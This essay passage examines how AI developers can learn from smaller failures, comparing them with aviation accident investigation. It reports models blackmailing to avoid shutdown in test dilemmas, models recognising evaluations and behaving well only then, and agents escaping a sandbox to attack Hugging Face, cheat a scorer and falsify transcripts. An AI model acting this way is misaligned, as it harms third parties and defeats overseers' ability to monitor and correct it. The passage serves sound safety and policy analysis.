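Yudkowsky's defenders reply that experiments teach developers something, but may not teach them enough. De Havilland learned a good deal from its pressure tests on the Comet's cabin, but not how soon a cabin in service could fail. This reply is fair to Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, but the claim that developers *may* not learn enough is much weaker than his usual view that they almost certainly won't.

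This leaves a narrower disagreement about how well lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky compares the problem to choosing someone to look after a billion dollars by first lending them ten dollars. A thief willing to wait for the billion would also return the ten dollars, so repayment doesn't prove honesty.

Such tests are useful only if a misaligned system would sometimes fail them. Suppose developers initially think a system is 50% likely to be misaligned, and that an aligned system would pass every test. If a misaligned system would also pass every test, because it knows that it would not yet gain by cheating, the developers learn nothing however many tests they run. If it would fail one test in a hundred, its chance of passing a hundred in a row is 0.99^100, or 37%. After a hundred passes, the probability that the system is misaligned falls from 50% to 0.37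 ÷ 1.37, or 27%, and after five hundred it is below 1%.

The calculation treats each test as an independent chance for a deceptive system to slip up. This overestimates the chance of catching it, because a system that spots one test will probably spot others like it. Marks argues, in effect, that early deceivers will slip up often enough for researchers to study them, while Yudkowsky fears that the systems able to take over will not slip up at all.

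Christiano sounded less hopeful about learning from failure in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He was not confident that the breakdown would show anyone how to fix it. A model that hacks into another company's computers to score well on a task may be doing much the same thing as a more capable model that tries to take over the US government.

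If Christiano is right, small failures may warn developers of a problem without showing them how to fix it. Developers who penalize the bad behavior they detect may teach a model to avoid detection. After the Windsor accident, by contrast, the NTSB could tell the FAA within four weeks how to fix the DC-10. Christiano was recruiting for a research program meant to develop an alternative to existing methods, so he had a reason to stress their limits. But his figure also implies a 70–80% chance that existing methods could work all the way to superhuman AI if developers applied them well enough.

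### Does alignment training carry over?

The best-documented evidence comes from a failure at Anthropic. In 2025 the company put AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that some, including its own Claude 4 models, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the company's safety training had not carried over to these dilemmas. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with users, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own, using software tools such as email.

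Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of dilemma, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

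Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which a *person* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but about 3 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behavior. The results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

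In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also lasted through later training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

The results support both sides. Lessons can carry over to quite different situations, as Christiano and Marks expected. But training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving results on the separate audits, so a developer relying on the score would have been misled. Anthropic had used such training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

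Sonnet 4.5 was also good at recognizing tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says the model scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's evaluations because it recognized that they were evaluations. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would get the same score. Anthropic's researchers discovered the problem using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

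In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but first had them read different documents about how they were supposed to behave. The models ended up with different values. Developers can therefore use such documents to influence what a model learns from its alignment training, but they cannot predict the result from that training alone.

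OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports more discouraging results from using documents to shape a model's behavior. Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI used a different model and different documents from Anthropic's, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a method that works in one laboratory may not work in another.

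Anthropic's own interpretability team is cautious about the company's results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was judging many efforts, while Kutasov and colleagues measured a few of the most successful ones, so both may be right.

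Lindsey also compares weaker models with stronger ones, which most of these experiments do not. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases, this check worked on one generation and became less dependable on the next. Developers noticed in time to work on other methods, such as inspecting a model's internal activity.

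Quick trial and error works on problems that developers can measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and privacy violations, and improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. But the scores came from known tests for known failures, and Kutasov and colleagues had shown how much a test score can improve without the model behaving better in general.

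These experiments mostly measure whether good behavior carries over from one situation to another in a model of roughly the same ability. The dispute is about whether it carries over to a much more capable model that could take over, which nobody can test safely. Researchers can at least track whether each method works better or worse from one generation of models to the next. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about later ones.

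### Surviving more than one try

If developers get through the first critical try, they may face another with the next system. Let *p*ₙ be the probability that the *n*th system causes an irrecoverable failure, given that none of the earlier ones did. The chance of surviving *N* systems is then

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N* in the last term.

When the risks are small, this is close to e^(−*s*), where *s* is the sum of all the risks so far. If companies go on building such systems forever, the chance of lasting survival stays above zero only if every *p*ₙ is below 1 and the sum of them all is finite. The table compares three cases that all start with a 1% risk:

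| Systems built | Risk stays at 1% | Risk is 1% divided by *n* | Risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 98% |

With a steady 1% risk per system, survival becomes less likely than not after 69 systems. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each system, the risks add up to only 2%, and nearly all the danger is in the first few systems. The middle column shows that a falling risk does not always make survival likely in the long run. There, the risk is 1% divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the chance of survival eventually approaches zero. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance is still 87% after a million systems.

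In practice, the size of the early risks matters more than how risk behaves over an endless series of systems. If the first system carries a 50% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is only 29%. The series of risks may also end, since governments could ban more powerful systems or an aligned AI could help people defend themselves against misaligned ones.

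Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball stands for a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects to treating each draw as independent, because that ignores how progress could make later draws safer. The same objection applies to the column with a steady 1% risk. Developers who learn from each system should be able to reduce the risk from the next, if their lessons carry over. The risk could also rise if systems become more capable faster than developers learn to align them.

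If one crash had been enough to end all flying, aviation would have ended long ago. The third-generation Boeing 737 is one of the safest airliners ever built, yet 23 were lost in 144 million flights up to the end of 2025. At that accident rate, the chance of completing that many flights without a loss is e^(−23), or about one in ten billion. The 737s kept flying because people were still there after each accident to fix the remaining aircraft. AI developers could not learn from an irrecoverable failure in this way, so they would have to reduce the risk by learning from successes, near misses and smaller failures.

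## AI incident reporting and what it lacks

AI developers have already had smaller failures to learn from. As Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that summer that models they were testing had hacked real computer systems. People could investigate and correct these failures afterward, as they can after a plane crash. But the company whose model failed has usually decided who investigates, how much they see and what changes.

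### A database without investigators

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation's shared records of accidents and incidents. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credited those records with much of the improvement in air travel's safety. Anyone can submit an article about an AI failure, and editors file all the articles about one event under the same number. Incident 3, for example, covers the two 737 MAX crashes. McGregor imagined an employee checking the database before a social network launched automatic translation. The employee would find that a mistranslation had turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them" and led to the user's arrest, and might decide to label every translation as machine-generated.

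The NTSB's database is useful mainly because investigators examine the wreckage before anyone files the report. The AI database's editors have to rely on news articles, and journalists seldom find out why a system failed. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied all 962 incidents then in the database. Since 2023 the editors had also looked for official responses from the companies responsible, and had tagged 163 articles as responses. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, and none gave enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

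Richards and colleagues think people can still learn from the database how companies and the public react to AI failures. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release, Microsoft published a blog post. When Microsoft's AI harmed another organization, the company opened a formal inquiry within a month. Some of the strongest demands for new laws followed fake nude images of schoolgirls, where nobody knew who had made or used the software. The sample is unrepresentative, since a few editors chose most of the articles and nearly all are in English. The number of entries also does not measure how often AI fails.

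Engineers did learn a great deal from one AI failure, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Carl Macrae identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public record. He could do so because it was a road accident and official investigators had published their findings. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues proposed investigating accidents with household robots just as rigorously, and keeping the search for causes separate from blame. Otherwise, they warned, a family whose robot failed to call for help after someone fell would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why.

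### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, which use software and take many steps without a person directing each one. The agents worked in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. On July 11 about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could cheat on it. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

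The attack had precursors. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On July 5 an outage connected to the message board led OpenAI to open a security incident. After the attack, the company took about another week to work out what was happening. On July 19 agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

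OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Such signals look more obvious in hindsight, but the June alert had already led staff to the right agents. OpenAI also concluded that guardrails it was using in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

OpenAI learned from the breach. It paused some work on new models, delayed the release of its Astra model, and planned tighter network controls, closer monitoring and a central team for incidents. It also found that its training might have encouraged the behavior. When their intended tools failed, some agents had exploited flaws in their environment instead, and training had rewarded them for finishing the task. This finding is almost as specific as the discovery of a missing lock ring, because it identifies rewards that OpenAI can change.

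Outsiders learned less. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at the company with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The researchers could not use the unreleased model that had run 95% of the agents. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack.

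Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They were not asked to examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, although the researchers reported no important cuts beyond those they had marked. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for their experiments. Unlike NTSB investigators, they needed an invitation, and they admitted worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They said this worry had affected their decisions about drafting and cuts, but they stood by their conclusions.

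The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated. This made the transcripts less trustworthy than flight recorder data, which is often damaged but not falsified by the aircraft.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 has required AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027, for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires reporting for the most capable models. The table compares these laws with the rules for American aviation.

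| | California | New York | European Union | US aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | "Critical safety incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" | "Serious incidents", such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure | Accidents and listed serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | State officials | The European Commission's AI Office | NTSB |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days | Immediately |
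| Who investigates | No independent body | No independent body | The developer, though the Commission can demand information and test the model | NTSB |
| Who can order a fix | Nobody; the state can seek fines | Nobody; fines reach $1 million for a first violation | The Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | FAA |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might notice that a company ignores its own alerts, but a yearly audit can't replace an investigation after an incident.

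California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which in effect writes tombstone safety into law. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts come close to that, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

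OpenAI notified European authorities, but EU law does not require an outside investigation after an incident, or require developers to share what they learn with one another. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is the nearest thing in AI to grounding an aircraft, but it would have been little use here because the model behind most of the attack had never been on the market.

The US government has begun to ask AI developers to disclose more about incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. A White House task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put a defense official in charge of designing a way for them to do that (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building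 Block of AI Governance*). The practices that three federal agencies published soon afterward are voluntary.

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the visa forms. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data, that outsiders investigate serious cases, and that governments try protecting companies that report early, much as the FAA protects pilots who report to NASA. Governments would also check that developers had made the fixes they promised. Without such rules, the public has mostly heard about incidents from AI companies, victims, researchers and government testers.

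### An accident board for AI

The Hugging Face breach brought calls for an AI version of the NTSB. In September 2026, experts asked for a new federal agency to investigate such cases, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, as DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). Others want to settle the government's role first. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposed a commission like those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks, though she would place independent reviewers with developers right away.

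The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that, to find the root cause of an incident, investigators would have to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally they would also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behavior went away. This would be like the Farnborough engineers putting another Comet in a water tank, and it may be just as necessary, since reading what an agent wrote does not show why its training produced the behavior.

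A common objection to a new agency is that politicians would control it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and auditors to a regulator under the White House. Recent history supports the worry. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major hacks. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members during an inquiry into Chinese intrusions at American phone companies. The board was created under an executive order, so an administration could shut it down without asking Congress. This is a good reason to create an AI board by statute and keep it outside any department, as Congress did with the NTSB in 1974.

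Companies can also object that investigators would see trade secrets. To protect them, OpenAI limited the researchers to thirty direct excerpts from its agents' reasoning. But companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and prospective buyers under strict terms, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that accredited outside auditors review developers regularly and after any serious incident. They concede that nobody can yet carry out the most demanding kind of audit, which would rule out significant deception by the company.

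Another suggestion is for the industry to police itself. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends following the example of nuclear power, whose American operators founded their own inspection institute after Three Mile Island. AI companies have the expertise and could start without waiting for Congress. But most American utilities in 1979 served separate regions, so they had little reason to hide their mistakes from one another, while AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers.

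A board modeled on the NTSB could not order changes, so another body would need the power to stop a model's use, as the FAA can ground aircraft. The DC-10's cargo door shows the danger of creating only an investigator. Three proposals before Congress, none of which is law, would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

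### When the model has already changed

Downer's three conditions for reliability were service experience, design stability and recursive practice. The most capable AI models get service experience very quickly. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each user had one conversation a week, one week without a catastrophe would put the catastrophe rate below 2.5 per billion conversations, by the rule of three. By comparison, jet airliners have taken more than sixty years to fly about two billion hours.

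Most of this experience comes from ordinary conversations, which are little help in predicting what hundreds of agents will do when they can communicate with one another and some have an impossible task. The Hugging Face attack began under those conditions. Public use could also provide no evidence about the unreleased model.

The designs also change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack in July, and by November the testing company Artificial Analysis was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Sol. In the 43 months that De Havilland Canada and the NTSB needed to deal with the Otter's lock ring, a developer that released a model every four months would have replaced its model ten times. Brundage and colleagues warn that because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it, an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to expire automatically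 once its main assumptions no longer hold.

Some lessons carry over to the next model better than others. A weak sandbox, an alert that staff dismissed and a reward for cheating were faults in how OpenAI worked, and they would have affected its next model too if nobody had corrected them. Lessons about how to train a particular model may not carry over as well, because training can improve a test score without improving behavior elsewhere, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail tests.

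Models from three companies broke into real systems during testing that summer, which suggests that the causes were not specific to one design. Developers could so learn from one another's incidents if they shared the evidence. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. But fixes that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

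### Would it help to wait?

Developers would have more time to learn from each model if the next one came later. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days.

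The Hugging Face breach gives a rough idea of how long is long enough. About seven weeks passed between the first signs in late May and OpenAI's discovery of the attack in mid-July. The company and the outside researchers published their reports almost six weeks later, on August 26. If a waiting period had started with the first signs:

| Length of wait | What OpenAI would have known at the end |
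|---|---|
| 14 days | That some agents were using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 60 days | That its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but not fully how or why |
| 90 days | Roughly what was in the published reports |

So 90 days would have been barely enough, and the outside researchers called their investigation brief. A better incident team might have needed much less time, since staff had most of the necessary clues by June 27.

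Waiting is useful only if people find the cause before the wait ends. BOAC suspended Comet flights for ten weeks after the Elba breakup, then resumed them with the cause still unknown. Somebody also needs the authority to extend the wait if the investigation is unfinished. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, far longer than any fixed period Amodei has suggested.

A pause by one company may not slow AI much either. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though it is continuing smaller-scale research. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A legal wait that bound every company could have a larger effect, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture",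 meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in November. This is closer to how the FAA certifies an aircraft than a fixed schedule would be, but it needs a good measure of capability. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

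### What a warning shot changes

A warning shot is a harmful but recoverable failure that reveals a danger before something worse happens. Muncaster (2026, *OpenAI*) reports that OpenAI used the phrase for the Hugging Face breach. Some people hope such an event will persuade companies and governments to act while they still can.

There is some evidence for this hope. Within four months of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had delayed a model, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, the White House had demanded prompt disclosure and members of Congress had proposed a review board, although nobody had died. The FAA took much longer to respond to the Nashville cargo fire, which also killed nobody. But most of the response to the Hugging Face incident consists of proposals and voluntary measures, and OpenAI's delay was short, since it had released Astra by November.

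Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) offer a reason to expect this in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but organizations failed to act. They find the same conditions in the technology industry, including constant rush, reluctance to hear bad news and too much faith in technical fixes. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction from these ordinary causes. But their argument should also worry people who fear an irrecoverable failure, because it means a clear warning may not be enough.

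A warning shot can also lead to the wrong correction, as the Colgan crash did with the 1,500-hour rule. OpenAI's remedies address the problem better, since they cover monitoring and training as well as network security. But thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contained little about how its managers made decisions or about its safety culture. People decided on June 27 to let the test continue, and a stronger sandbox would not have changed that decision.

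The next warning may also be more serious. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, wrote that the incident was far larger and more complex than earlier cases of misalignment, and that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory".

### Would anyone notice the next one?

Warnings help only if people notice them and act. Suppose that one AI failure in a hundred is irrecoverable, and that developers notice and properly correct a fraction *d* of the others. The chance that an irrecoverable failure comes before the first correction is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99*d*). This is about 2% if developers correct half of the recoverable failures, 9% if they correct a tenth, and 50% if they correct one in a hundred. The 1% is only an assumption, and one correction would not end the danger, but the chance depends heavily on how many failures developers notice and correct. OpenAI's alert of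 June 27 would not count toward *d*, because staff saw the problem and let the test go on.

The best outside evidence on detection is a review that METR published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Models are becoming more capable, so that reason will get weaker.

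METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR's criticism does not show that the risk has risen, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders examine its claim. But METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and they suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.
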